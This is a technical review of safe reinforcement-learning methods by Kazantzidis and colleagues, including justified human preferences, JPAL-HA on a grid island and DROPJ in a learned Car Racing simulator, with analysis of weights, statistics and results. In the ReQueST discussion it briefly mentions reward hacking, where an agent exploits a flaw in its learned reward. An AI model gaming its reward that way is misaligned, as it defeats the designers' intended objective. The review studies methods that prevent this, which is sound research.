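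That argument assumes that each clip has its own separate score and that training never ends, but a real reward model uses one set of parameters for all clips, and its training stops. In one planning step that Kazantzidis and colleagues illustrate, the predicted totals of fifteen candidate plans range from −1.55, for steering fully right throughout, to 0.80, for a brief turn followed by driving straight. That range of 2.35 is less than the 3.30 that separates the fastest and slowest safe clips in the example. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the plans are 15 steps long and the clips are 20, but they suggest that the scores stay well short of the limit.

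Good scores would still not guarantee safe driving. The agent runs each plan in a learned simulator, adds up the predicted rewards, and follows the plan with the highest total. The simulator may predict that the car stays on the road when it would not, and a plan may lead somewhere that no clip covered.

The researchers prove the theorem for one safety justification and call the extension to several straightforward. However, the extension requires safety weights above w_def, and in all but one of the weight settings they report for the game with both potholes and other cars, w_def is 1, which no safety weight can exceed. Some of those settings put a safety weight at 0.98, below the default, so the order of severity cannot come from the weights either, and the designer has to set it separately.

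### Safety gains by discounting other preferences

When a plain preference already gives μ = 1, adding a safety justification with w_s = 1 doesn't change the label. For example, a person who prefers the road to the grass gives a label of 1 with or without a reason. Only pairs of safe clips get a different label, 0.75 instead of 1, so the method makes safety relatively more important by reducing the importance of everything else. Kazantzidis and colleagues partly confirm this by noting that weights of 1 and 1 are effectively plain preferences with "equal" allowed.

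The method needs a mixture of pairs that contain an unsafe clip and pairs that don't. The reasons would change no labels if every pair contained an unsafe clip, and would only compress the rewards if every pair were safe. The method uses the safety answers mainly to identify which preferences to discount.

The discount can still be effective. In the racing game, lowering w_def from 1 to 0.75 with w_s fixed at 1 reduced the share of steps on the grass from 6.3 per cent to zero, while the average score fell from 2,423 to 2,097. Some loss of speed is expected when preferences for the faster car count for less.

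A designer could instead keep default preferences at full strength and count each safety pair twice in the loss. At P = 0.5, this would also make the safety gradient twice as large as the default one. But the default gaps would no longer have a limit, and the argument for w_s = 1 would fail. The paper's comparison of its method to an importance-weighted objective is therefore only partly right. Giving a default pair half weight slows its effect on the scores, whereas labeling it 0.75 also sets the score gap at which that effect stops.

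Discounting default preferences is risky when some of them reflect caution. In the obstacle game, people marked down clips that ended with the car heading for an obstacle it had not yet reached. These answers counted as default preferences because no collision had occurred. Kazantzidis and colleagues kept w_def at 1 as their reference in this game because the default justification was indirectly helping safety. A lower weight would have reduced the influence of these answers on what the agent learned.

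### Two unsafe clips and the label 0.5

The reward model cannot learn from a label of 0.5 that both clips in a pair were unsafe, and such pairs were probably common. If the program draws the two clips independently and 325 of 428 pairs contain at least one unsafe clip, about half of all clips are unsafe and about a quarter of all pairs contain two unsafe clips. This estimate is rough, since the labellers also skipped many pairs, some because both clips were unsafe.

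Kazantzidis and colleagues skipped, for example, pairs in which one car was returning from the grass to the road while the other was leaving the road. Both clips were unsafe, so the program would have labeled them equal, and they feared that this would mislead the reward model. They also skipped pairs in which one car was returning to the road and the other was staying on the grass. The agent therefore never gets a direct comparison showing that a car on the grass should head back. It has to infer this from the scores of individual steps, which works only if steps on the road come to score higher than steps on the grass.

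A label of 0.5 also affects training differently from no label. If the model has learned that a car deep in the grass is worse than one touching the kerb, and gives the second car a 0.9 probability of being preferred, a label of 0.5 produces a slope of 0.4 and training pushes the two scores back together. Leaving the pair out would preserve the distinction.

Other comparisons can recover part of the lost information. If people also ranked one of the two unsafe clips below a safe clip, its score falls, and the 0.5 label lowers the other clip's score too. But a group of unsafe clips that people have compared only with each other can end up anywhere on the scale.

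The program has already collected the safety answers, so it could train on them directly, for instance by adding a loss that pushes every unsafe clip's score below zero and every safe clip's score above it. This would also give the rewards a zero point, which comparisons cannot provide. In the 2022 method by Kazantzidis and colleagues, the warning is useful beyond its label even when both moves are fatal, because the agent responds to it by asking about other moves.

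## Using a warning to choose the next question

Kazantzidis and colleagues call their 2022 algorithm JPAL-HA, short for Justified Human Preferences for Active Learning with Hypothetical Actions. After a warning, the agent asks the person hypothetical queries about moves it could make from the same cell but has not made. The answers should keep it from drowning when it later acts in that cell without asking.

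### The parts that come from Parenting

JPAL-HA extends Frye and Feige's Parenting algorithm, which is named after how parents stop a toddler who is about to do something dangerous and give older children feedback afterwards. Before a move in unfamiliar surroundings, the agent draws two different moves from its policy and asks the person which one to make. The person chooses one, answers "either" if they are equally good, or answers "neither" if both are too dangerous, in which case the agent draws again. When the agent acts without asking, it sometimes records what it does. Later it shows the person two recordings that start in the same state, one with the move its policy rated most probable and one with a different move.

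The answer "neither" is already a kind of warning, but the agent makes little use of it. Frye and Feige define training labels for a preference and for a tie, but not for two dangerous moves. A person who picks one of the moves also cannot add that the other was fatal. JPAL-HA lets the person attach a warning to any answer given before a move.

Parenting and JPAL-HA also differ in the questions they ask after the agent has acted. A Parenting agent has to make the unusual move to record it, which is risky near water. A JPAL-HA agent records its most probable move and a random one but carries out only the most probable one, so it can later ask about the pair without having made the random move.

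JPAL-HA keeps Parenting's rule of asking with probability p^f, where f counts earlier questions. Parenting counts them over all places with the same contents in the four neighbouring cells, so questions on one open beach also make the agent less likely to ask on another. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe f as the number of questions asked from the current state. They tested two values of p:

| Earlier questions | Chance of asking, p = 0.95 | Chance of asking, p = 0.8 |
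|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The formula does not depend on the person's answers. JPAL-HA uses the same p in every state, so a cell where the person has just warned about water becomes familiar as quickly as one in the middle of the beach. A designer could instead set p to 0.95 in states with a warning and 0.8 elsewhere, which would concentrate later questions along the shore.

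JPAL-HA leaves out maturation, a later stage in which a Parenting agent learns from longer and longer clips. Once its policy for single moves has settled, the agent trains a second policy on clips of two moves, and so on. In a two-move clip, the new policy picks the first move and the old policy picks the second. Frye and Feige explain this with a chess player who can see only one move ahead. If the new policy chose both moves, the clip might end on the first step of a brilliant plan, and the player would rate it poorly. When the old policy chooses the last move, the clip ends on a move the player can recognize as good. JPAL-HA compares only single moves, so the person has to know which single move is better, which is easy on the island but would be hard in chess.

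### The steps of the algorithm

At each step, the agent first draws a random number to decide whether to ask. If it asks, the step goes as follows:

1. The agent samples two moves from its policy.
2. The person prefers one or calls them equal, and adds a warning if at least one would lead to death.
3. If there is no warning, the agent stores the comparison with its graded label μ and makes the preferred move.
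4. If there is a warning, the agent asks about other moves from the same cell, stores what it learns, and makes the best safe move it has found.
5. The agent trains its policy on all the answers stored so far.

If the agent does not ask, it may record a pair of moves or ask about a recorded pair. It then makes its most probable move and trains as before.

An agent that asks will not drown on that step, provided the person answers correctly and at least one move is safe. The deaths therefore come from steps when the agent relies on its policy alone. The follow-up questions help by giving the policy information about more of the available moves before the agent acts in that position without asking.

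They are also short. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that in most cases the person only has to say whether the other move would have been safe. That answer and what the person has already said are enough to fill in a new comparison.

### One warning at the water's edge

Suppose the robot reaches a corner of the shore for the first time. The goal is above it, dry land is to its right, and water is to its left and below it.

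| Question | Answer | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left? | Up, with a warning | Up is safe, left is fatal |
| Would right have been safe? | Yes | Right is safe |
| Would down have been safe? | No | Down is fatal |
| Up or right? | Up | Up is the better of the safe moves |

The warning alone means only that at least one of the two moves is fatal. But the person would have rated two fatal moves as equal, so if they preferred one move, the agent can infer that the other is fatal.

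Four moves form six pairs. The person has compared only one pair, but the two yes/no answers let the agent label four more, for a total of five. Both safe moves beat both fatal moves, which accounts for four of the five, and the two fatal moves tie. Only the comparison between the two safe moves, up and right, needs another preference.

This example assumes that the agent considers every remaining move. The published pseudocode only calls a routine that generates the hypothetical actions, so it doesn't specify how many the agent considers or when it stops. If the agent stopped at the first safe alternative, it might never ask about moving down, and could drown by doing so on a later visit.

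A follow-up question about moves near a known danger is also likely to be informative. If a third of the remaining moves there are fatal, a yes/no answer about one of them gives about 0.92 bits on average, roughly twice as much as when one in ten is fatal.

However, the agent asks these questions only if one of the two moves it proposed was fatal. In the corner, five of the six possible pairs include a move into the water. On a straight shoreline, only one move is fatal, and three of the six pairs leave it out. If all four moves are equally likely, half of the first questions there produce no warning, and the agent moves on without learning about the water beside it.

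The answers after each warning also cover only the four cells around the robot. This limits the benefit Kazantzidis and colleagues describe, that hypothetical actions let the agent "more effectively map out unsafe areas". To learn about the next stretch of shore, the agent has to go there and ask again, or its policy network has to generalise from the first place to the second. The network in Frye and Feige's experiments had a separate part that received only the four neighbouring cells, which should make it easy to learn that moving into water is bad anywhere. Kazantzidis and colleagues say only that their network takes in the whole board.

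JPAL-HA needs no model of its environment to ask such questions, because the person predicts what would happen. Anyone who can see the island can do this, but it is much harder to judge whether a particular turn of the wheel would take a moving car off the road. Steering is also continuous, so there would be no short list of remaining moves to go through.

### Results of the simulated runs

The researchers ran three versions of the algorithm 1,000 times each on a modified island: Parenting, Parenting with only the warnings added, and the full JPAL-HA. A run ended when the agent found the fastest route to the goal. In this "conservative" setting, p was 0.95. Whenever the agent acted without asking, it had a 0.8 probability of recording a pair and a 0.8 probability of asking about a recorded pair. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

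| | Parenting | With warnings | With warnings and hypothetical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths during training | 0.07 (0.27) | 0.04 (0.23) | 0.02 (0.15) |
| Questions before acting | 26.25 (5.8) | 31.12 (8.21) | 25.92 (6.53) |
| Questions after the fact | 1.32 (1.32) | 1.63 (1.54) | 1.47 (1.45) |
| Steps | 37.72 (14.25) | 41.94 (15.58) | 37.76 (14.5) |

Over 1,000 runs, these means amount to about 70, 40 and 20 deaths. The difference between Parenting and the full method is clearly more than chance (p < 10⁻⁵). Kazantzidis and colleagues call the drop from 0.04 to 0.02 a slight further improvement and give no p-value for it. The drop is about 2.3 standard errors when calculated from the rounded means, but the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5. So it is less certain that follow-up questions prevent deaths beyond those the warnings already prevent.

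Warnings without follow-ups slowed learning. The agent asked 19 per cent more questions and took 11 per cent more steps than under Parenting. The milder label for default preferences probably explains part of these increases, because it keeps harmless detours in the policy and therefore in the agent's questions. Compared with Parenting, the agent asked about 160 extra questions for each death the warnings prevented.

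Adding hypothetical actions removed that disadvantage. But the full method needed about as many questions and steps as Parenting, and the small differences were not significant. The researchers write that hypothetical actions let the agent investigate dangerous areas faster, but the table supports this only when the full method is compared with the version that used only warnings. They did not measure how soon the agent identified the fatal moves, which would have tested the claim directly.

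All three versions relied heavily on the person. The full method asked about 26 questions in 38 steps, and the person may have decided an even larger share of the training steps. The agent acted without asking on about 12 steps per run, so with a recording probability of 0.8 it should have made nine or ten recordings, but the reported average is 1.76. The other two versions show a similar gap. The step total may include steps taken to test whether the policy was already optimal. If so, the person decided about nine in ten of the training steps, and the experiment shows little about how safely the agent behaves on its own.

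The results from the "relaxed" setting support the same conclusion. With p at 0.8 and the other two probabilities at 0.5, the full method averaged 0.13 deaths and 24.02 questions before acting. The agent asked two fewer questions and died more than six times as often, although the change in the other two probabilities may have contributed. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider the increase acceptable and present p as a way to trade safety against the burden on the person. But 0.13 is nearly twice the death rate of Parenting in the conservative setting, where the agent asked 26.25 questions. On this island, the choice of probabilities affected safety at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

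### Whether the follow-ups count as questions

The researchers also claim that JPAL-HA improves safety without more interactions with the user. Whether this is true depends on how they counted the hypothetical follow-up queries. Their results have no separate row for these, and it is unclear from the 2022 paper whether the 25.92 questions before acting include them. Elsewhere the researchers say a typical run takes 27 questions in total, which matches the 27.39 they report for questions before and after acting combined. So the follow-ups are either part of the 25.92 or missing from the total.

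If the count leaves out follow-up questions, a single follow-up per run would erase the full method's advantage over Parenting, which was only 0.33 fewer questions before acting per run. The full method asked 5.2 fewer questions than the version with warnings alone, and three warnings with two follow-ups each would cancel that difference. The burden might still be lower because a yes/no answer takes less effort than a comparison, but showing this would require measuring effort.

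The count could also affect the agent's behaviour, because f depends on it. If follow-ups count, one question and two follow-ups in the corner example would raise f to 3, and the chance of asking on the next visit would be 0.86. If they don't count, the chance would be 0.95. Counting them would therefore make the agent ask less often in places where it had received a warning. This may be reasonable once it knows about every move there, but the agent would also ask fewer questions before acting, and the follow-ups would be no more informative.

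### Eight people and a small robot

Kazantzidis and colleagues then had eight people train a small physical robot, a Thymio, on a floor laid out like the island. Participants answered by keyboard. Training took an average of 5 minutes 4 seconds (standard deviation 51 seconds), compared with 3 minutes 45 seconds (standard deviation 46 seconds) when the same people did the task entirely on a computer.

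The researchers report a response time of 5.9 seconds per question, which they calculated by dividing the best computer time, 2 minutes 40 seconds, by 27 questions. They used the best time because they assumed most people could reach it with practice. The average computer time gives 8.3 seconds per question. If the participants also answered follow-ups that the researchers did not count, the time per answer was shorter than either figure.

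The trial shows that people can teach a physical robot this way in a few minutes. It provides little evidence about safety, because the researchers don't report on deaths or wrong answers, and nobody trained the robot with Parenting for comparison. All eight participants worked with the same random seed, chosen because it gave average results in simulation. The researchers noticed that answering took participants minimal mental effort, but they report no measurement of it.

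A small robot can wait eight seconds for an answer, but a car in traffic can't. In their 2026 conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude that continuous supervision places an infeasible burden on people, because the agent has to pick the exact moments to ask and pause its task each time. They count their own 2022 method among those that are hard to scale to complex environments.

### Hypothetical behaviour longer than one move

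The idea of hypothetical questions came from ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A question in ReQueST covers a whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, so it can show dangers that take several moves to appear, such as a path onto a spit.

An agent cannot ask the person to imagine a whole trajectory, so ReQueST needs a learned simulator. According to DeepMind's (2019) summary, the method starts with one model that generates starting states and another that predicts how the environment responds to actions. ReQueST uses these models to construct a trajectory from scratch, and the person labels it with rewards. A neural network learns to predict those labels, and then ReQueST constructs the next trajectory. All of this happens before any agent acts in the real environment.

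The program looks for the trajectory that maximises an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how much an answer would teach the reward model. Like Christiano and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues train several reward models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. Suppose three models give a walk along the beach the scores 1, 1 and 1, and a walk around the end of a spit the scores 1, −4 and −10. With a formula that favours disagreement, the program asks about the spit, even if the agent has never been near it and nobody has given a warning.

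JPAL-HA can't look that far ahead, but a warning can reveal a danger even when the agent isn't uncertain. If all three models score quicksand the same as ordinary sand, this formula won't lead the program to ask about it. A JPAL-HA agent that happens to propose a step into the quicksand gets a warning whatever its policy predicts. The program could combine the two kinds of question by constructing trajectories near every place where a person has given a warning.

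In ReQueST, the person also gives a different kind of answer. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reimplemented it for their car-racing game, the person labelled what the car did as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model turned these labels into rewards of 10, 0 and −1. Unlike a preference, an "unsafe" label does not depend on what the other option was. But the designer still has to choose the rewards. With these values, the car loses 9 points for nine steps on the grass and earns 10 for one new piece of track, so it can gain reward overall by cutting a corner.

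Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and on the racing game. Its reward models transferred better than those of earlier methods to environments with different starting states. They also learned to detect unsafe states. Before deployment, ReQueST corrected reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the learned reward.

The simulator has to learn from real experience, though. The researchers used random trajectories and noted that safe expert demonstrations could in principle replace them. On the island, random moves near the shore would drown the robot, so collecting the data brings back some of the danger. Safe demonstrations avoid this, but a simulator trained only on them may wrongly predict what happens when the robot enters the water. Constructing the trajectories is also slow. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 3 minutes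 14 seconds for one 50-step clip, so their 2026 method has a person play in the simulator instead.

### Choosing the form of the question as well

JPAL-HA already asks two kinds of question, first a comparison and then, after a warning, yes/no questions. The order is fixed, and all the questions concern the agent's current cell, except those about recorded pairs. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* proposes that the agent choose both the state to ask about and the format of the question. In its main example, an agent must reach a goal without breaking any vases. The agent identifies critical states and asks about them in different formats, using those that demand less effort where they are sufficient. The paper also notes that learning from a single format can bias the data, and cites a study in which users were generally willing to answer in more than one.

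On the island, such an agent could ask for yes/no answers along the shore and comparisons inland, where every move is safe and only speed matters. It would not have to wait until it proposed a fatal move. But to choose the right format, it would first need some idea of where the shore is, which a JPAL-HA agent gets from the person's first warning.

The island is too small to show how much choosing better questions helps. It has at most a few dozen cells, and a person who can see them all could mark the water once before training. Follow-up questions would matter more in an environment too large to mark in advance, where people recognise a danger only when the agent gets close to it. Neither the simulated runs nor the robot trial tested JPAL-HA in such an environment.

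## Learning from justified comparisons in a simulator

A moving car cannot wait for a person to answer questions, so Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn from the answers before it drives in the real environment. In their method, Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications (DROPJ), a person first drives in a learned simulator, the "dream world", and then compares clips of that drive. The real environment in the experiments is itself a video game, Car Racing, in which a car seen from above has to cover as much of a winding track as possible.

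### The four steps of DROPJ

The method starts from recordings of earlier drives. The researchers made theirs by playing the game on a keyboard for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They then trained two networks on the recordings, which contain images and actions but no rewards. The first network compresses each image from 21,168 numbers to 32, called the latent state z, and can turn z back into an image. The second predicts the next z from the current one, the action and a memory h of what happened before. Training both took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

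In the second step, a person drives in this simulator. Each predicted z becomes the input for the next prediction, so the simulator can run without the game. A monitor shows the image decoded from each z, and the person steers with the arrow keys, as in the original. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough for Car Racing. The driver explored the track freely and left the road on purpose.

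For the third step, the program draws pairs of 20-step clips at random from these drives. The person compares them in the clip-by-clip format, and a reward model learns from the graded labels, usually with weights of 1 for safety and 0.75 for the default justification. The model scores h, z and the action instead of the image, so it can take recent movement into account. At the speed the person drove, each clip lasts only about 0.6 seconds.

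In the fourth step, the agent drives using model predictive control, a technique that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, rather than a trained policy. It generates 15 sequences of 15 actions. Some are fixed, such as driving straight or braking, and others combine two manoeuvres, such as turning left for ten steps and then driving straight for five. The simulator predicts where each sequence leads, and the reward model adds up the predicted rewards. The agent carries out the first four actions of the best sequence, encodes the image it now sees and plans again.

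Because every plan starts from a real image, the simulator's errors can build up for only 15 steps. But 15 steps cover less than half a second, so a danger further ahead affects the car's choice of plan only if the reward model already gives a low score to driving towards it.

### Training without new accidents

Training causes no new violations in the real environment because the agent doesn't act there until training ends. For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained DRQV2, a reinforcement learning algorithm for image-based tasks, in the game itself and gave it the true score. It spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its final score of around 2,800.

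The zero for DROPJ does not include steps on the grass in the recordings. The recordings need some of these steps because a simulator trained only on safe drives may be wrong about what happens off the road. The researchers therefore want the recordings to include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. If a real failure would be catastrophic, such as falling off a cliff, they would treat the area near the edge as unsafe and record the agent there.

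An earlier experiment suggests that recordings of near misses can be enough. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, applied ReQueST to a game in which an agent collects apples on a platform and can fall off the side. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours recording 15,000 runs, and sometimes fell off by accident. In one test, the researchers removed every run with a fall, retrained the simulator, collected new human feedback and retrained the reward model. The agent's safety did not change significantly, probably because the contractors had instructions to give negative scores close to the edge, and the safe runs already showed that area. On a race track, the same approach would make the car avoid some usable road, because it would have to treat the strip next to the grass as unsafe.

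The contractors' falls also accounted for most of the unsafe behaviour in that project. Rahtz and colleagues counted 3 to 20 times fewer violations than with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the number would have been close to zero without the falls. A learned simulator thus moves the risk from the agent to the people who make the recordings. This is worthwhile when people already know how to avoid the danger, as they do with cliffs and traffic.

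### Safety and speed in Car Racing

To find out what the justifications add, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with two variants that use plain preferences. DROP makes the person choose one of the clips or skip the pair, while DROPe also allows "equal". Two settings in the public code, ilkaza's *DROPJ*, switch between the three. Each variant used 500 comparisons, and the resulting model drove ten episodes on random tracks. The car earned 10 points for each new patch of track and lost 1 for each step on the grass or kerb.

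The DROPJ car never touched the grass in these episodes and scored 2,097 on average, while the DROPe car spent 6.3 per cent of its steps there and scored 2,423. DROPJ slowed down in turns, whereas the other cars often kept going and briefly ran onto the grass or spun out. These are the p-values for the differences, corrected for the number of comparisons:

| DROPJ compared with | Time on grass | Score |
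|---|---|---|
| Plain preferences without "equal" (DROP) | 0.0036 | 0.1624 |
| Plain preferences with "equal" (DROPe) | 0.0215 | 0.0058 |

So DROPJ was safer than both variants, but its lower score was statistically significant only against DROPe. With ten episodes per model, the test against DROP could easily have missed a moderate difference.

DROPJ scores 326 points, or 13 per cent, less than DROPe, and the gap in track covered is slightly larger. The DROPe car loses 63 points by spending 6.3 per cent of its 1,000 steps on the grass, so it must have covered about 249 patches of track to score 2,423. The DROPJ car must have covered about 210, or 16 per cent fewer. Kazantzidis and colleagues would accept this loss in a city centre but not in an actual race.

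The p-values come from comparing ten episodes driven by one trained model of each kind, and the researchers had picked the best model of each kind by its score and its time on the grass. The tests therefore show that this DROPJ model drives more safely on new tracks than these two other models. They do not measure how much the result would vary if somebody drove in the simulator again, answered new questions and retrained the reward model. A model trained on a second person's answers to the same questions also stayed off the grass, which makes a lucky result less likely. DROPJ needed about 300 comparisons to reach its minimum time on the grass.

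### Sixteen combinations of weights

Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained models with other weights for safety (w_s) and for the default justification (w_def). Each cell gives the average score, with the share of steps on the grass in brackets:

| | w_s = 0.6 | w_s = 0.75 | w_s = 0.9 | w_s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_def = 0.6 | 446 (47.5%) | 1,082 (21.4%) | 1,272 (13.1%) | 1,986 (0.2%) |
| w_def = 0.75 | −235 (50.9%) | 1,014 (19.2%) | 1,332 (11.7%) | 2,097 (0%) |
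| w_def = 0.9 | −365 (56.7%) | −173 (53.6%) | 1,095 (21.7%) | 2,034 (1.1%) |
| w_def = 1 | −658 (76.5%) | −689 (78.8%) | 547 (19.2%) | 2,423 (6.3%) |

The right-hand column supports the method. When the safety weight is 1, the car stays off the grass better with any of the three lower default weights than with plain preferences (the bottom right cell). The exact discount matters little, so a designer who picked 0.6 or 0.9 instead of 0.75 would still have got a fairly safe car.

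The results are less encouraging in the three cells where the safety weight is higher than the default weight but below 1 (0.75 with 0.6, 0.9 with 0.6, and 0.9 with 0.75). Theorem 1 covers all three, yet the car spent between 11.7 and 21.4 per cent of its steps on the grass and scored about half as much as with plain preferences. Ranking safety above speed was not enough to make the car safe unless the safety weight was exactly 1. This fits the argument that a weight of 1 removes the limit on the reward gap, while 0.9 caps it at 2.20.

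The car fails almost completely at the settings in the lower left. With a default weight of 1 and a safety weight of 0.6, it spent 765 of 1,000 steps on the grass and scored −658, so it covered only about 11 new patches. It probably left the road soon after the start and never returned.

Finding good weights by trial also involves unsafe driving. If each of the 16 models drove ten full episodes, together they spent about 48,000 steps on the grass, nearly as many as DRQV2 did while learning. In a game this does not matter. With a physical car, a designer would have to test the weights in the simulator first and accept that a model may look safer there than it is. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that standard weights will emerge for common tasks, and suggest that an optimisation algorithm could learn the weights. But such an algorithm would need a measure of safety to optimise, which would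 have to come from the same kind of trial.

### Driving in the simulator or constructing clips

In ReQueST, a program takes over three minutes to construct each clip. The highest-scoring ReQueST model that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained for Car Racing needed 45 clips, which took 145 minutes to construct. The model they judged best on score and driving on grass together needed 75 clips, which took 242 minutes. For DROPJ, a person drove in the simulator for five minutes and produced 10,000 steps, over four times as many as the 45 clips contain.

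The time saved is so large that the details of the test hardly affect it, but they do affect how long the person has to wait. The person has to wait if each round of clips depends on their answers to the previous one. Rahtz and colleagues used only two rounds, the first with 500 clips from random actions and the second with 200 constructed clips, so a program could construct the whole second batch while the person was away.

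The evidence that the person's clips are also better for training is weaker. To test this, Kazantzidis and colleagues used a variant called DROS, in which the person labels single steps, as in ReQueST, but on clips from their own drives. DROS scored higher than ReQueST at every number of labels. Their conference paper reports a significant difference in score between ReQueST and every other method, but their longer paper reports p = 0.0605 for DROS against ReQueST in a one-sided test, and no difference in time on the grass. DROPJ did better than DROS on score (p = 0.0002) and time on the grass (p = 0.0149), so the change from labels to justified preferences has stronger support than the change in how the clips are made.

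The clips from the person's drives were more varied than those ReQueST constructed. On a measure of how much the states within a clip differ, the person's clips averaged 25.64 and ReQueST's averaged 14.38. In a plot of all the states, the person's clips were also spread broadly while ReQueST's formed tighter clusters, although ReQueST reached a few regions that the person had missed.

However, some useful questions are hard for a driver to think of. One search in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* looks for behaviour that the current reward model scores highly, so that a person can correct the model if the behaviour is bad. In DROPJ the person drives before any reward model exists, so they cannot know where it will go wrong. An agent that plans for the highest predicted reward is likely to find such mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the methods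 by training on the person's clips first and then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST, but they did not test this.

### Poorer simulators and changed tracks

The simulator in the main experiment was about as good as this design could get, since its prediction errors had stopped falling noticeably by 600 recordings. To see how much DROPJ depends on simulator quality, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained simulators on only 25 and 10 recordings, then repeated the driving and the questions for DROPe and DROPJ.

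With 25 recordings, the simulator could barely reproduce a turn, yet the car still handled turns on the real track. DROPJ's score fell only slightly and its car stayed almost entirely on the road, while DROPe declined more. Frequent replanning probably helps, because a poor prediction of the whole bend does little harm if the car uses only the next few steps before replanning. With 10 recordings, planning failed and neither variant managed more than trivial driving. The obstacle version of the game generally needed more recordings.

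The researchers also changed the track after training:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Driving the track in the opposite direction | The car still drove successfully |
| Wider road | Little loss |
| Narrower road | DROPe left the road unless the researchers adjusted its planner; DROPJ tried to stay on even when it barely fitted |
| Very sharp turns | DROPJ mostly stayed on the road, even if it had to stop |
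| Larger car | Slightly worse driving, with DROPJ still better at staying on the road |
| New colour for the grass or the road | Little loss |
| New colours for both | Large loss |

The narrow road and the sharp turns are the most interesting cases because they force a choice between progress and safety more often than an ordinary track does. DROPJ made the choice that its labels favour. But these observations are informal, and the researchers give no scores or grass rates for the changed tracks, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

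Kazantzidis and colleagues think the car fails with two new colours because its reward model associates grey with the road and green with the danger, and has no familiar colour to rely on when both change. The encoder may also contribute, since it has only compressed grey roads and green grass and could turn an unfamiliar image into a misleading z. In either case, the person's answer that a clip was unsafe did not indicate whether the colour or the surface was the problem. The researchers propose adding a few recordings and comparisons from the changed environment, or varying colours, textures and lighting in the original recordings.

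### Grass, potholes and other cars

Kazantzidis and colleagues built a harder version of the game, Obstacle Car Racing, to test several safety justifications at once. It adds potholes, which abruptly slow the car, and other cars that drive slowly along the track. This version needed more training, data and human input. The simulator for all three hazards trained for 42 hours on 800 recordings, and the person drove 60 episodes in it instead of ten. The number of comparisons rose from 500 to 1,000 with potholes and 1,500 with potholes and cars, partly because people had to skip more clips in which the simulator had produced nonsense.

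When grass and potholes were the only hazards, the discount worked as it had in the original game. With both safety weights at 1, lowering the default weight from 1 to 0.75 made the car drive on the grass less and hit fewer potholes. It also raised the score, because a car that gets stuck in potholes loses time. In the original game, safer driving lowered the score, partly because driving fast through a bend raised it even if the car sometimes ran onto the grass.

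Unequal safety weights made the car more careful about the hazard with the higher weight and less careful about the other. With 0.95 for potholes and 1 for grass, it almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the weights reversed, it stayed well away from potholes even if that meant driving on the grass. Lower weights made its driving worse overall. At 0.6 for grass, the car got lost off the road, and at 0.6 for potholes, it often got stuck.

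Adding the other cars changed the picture. The researchers used a weight of 1 for everything as their reference, which makes all the labels the same as for plain preferences. They then lowered one or two weights at a time:

| Weight lowered from 1 | Time on grass | Potholes hit | Cars hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to 0.75 | More | More | Fewer |
| Grass to 0.98 | More | Very few | None |
| Potholes to 0.98 | Slightly less | More | Slightly more |
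| Cars to 0.98 | Very little | Slightly more | More |
| Potholes and cars to 0.98 | Almost none | More | More |

These changes moved the risk from one hazard to another, and none improved safety on all three measures. The discount on default preferences, the core of the method in Car Racing, now made two of the three rates worse. Some of those preferences had been discouraging the car from heading towards obstacles. Such changes are still useful if one hazard is much worse than the others. A designer who cares most about collisions could lower the weight for grass to 0.98, at which the car hit no other cars in the test but drove off the road more.

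A change of only 0.02 matters this much because it limits the reward gap for one hazard but not the gaps for ordinary preferences such as driving faster. As a result, the car becomes careless about that hazard.

Lowering the weight for cars also made the agent hit more potholes, although the weight for potholes had not changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues watched the drives and found that a collision often pushed the agent's car into a nearby pothole. They call this the carry-over effect. With the weight for cars at 0.75, collisions became frequent enough to push the agent off its route. Lowering the weight for potholes had a weaker carry-over effect. The agent got stuck in potholes more often, and other cars occasionally ran into it.

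The label rule may add to the carry-over effect, because a clip with both a crash and a pothole counts only as a crash, so a lower weight for cars also weakens the label for the pothole. A designer needs to know how the hazards affect one another to set the weights well, and in a new environment might be able to learn this only by watching accidents.

The researchers report significance tests for the original game but not for this one. The agent again drove ten episodes in each setting, and the pothole and car rates depend on how many of each it happened to pass. The large shifts match what the researchers saw in the drives, but the slight ones could be due to chance.

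### From the game to a physical vehicle

Kazantzidis and colleagues raise only one concern about DROPJ: it needs past recordings and capable people to drive in the simulator and answer the questions. They acknowledge that both may be hard to find outside large industrial laboratories. Recordings are likely to be the bigger obstacle on real roads. To indicate the scale of data involved, they mention the world model V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and still needed further training on robot data.

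A game also makes it easy to tell what is unsafe. The camera looks straight down, every hazard is visible, and grass is always green. A physical car would meet dangers that its camera detects late or not at all, such as ice or a child behind a parked van. The person comparing clips would see only what the simulator could reconstruct, so even a careful person might call a clip with such a danger safe. As a next step, the researchers suggest a laboratory robot that navigates under an overhead camera, which would test the method on hardware but keep the clear view.

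Nearly all the results are based on one person's answers, and the second person answered questions only for the original game. Involving more people would take fairly little work, because the dataset linked from ilkaza's repository contains the recordings and the trained models. Another group could have ten new people drive in the existing simulator and answer 500 questions each, without recording new episodes or repeating the ten hours of training.

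## Reasons that point to a moment or a feature

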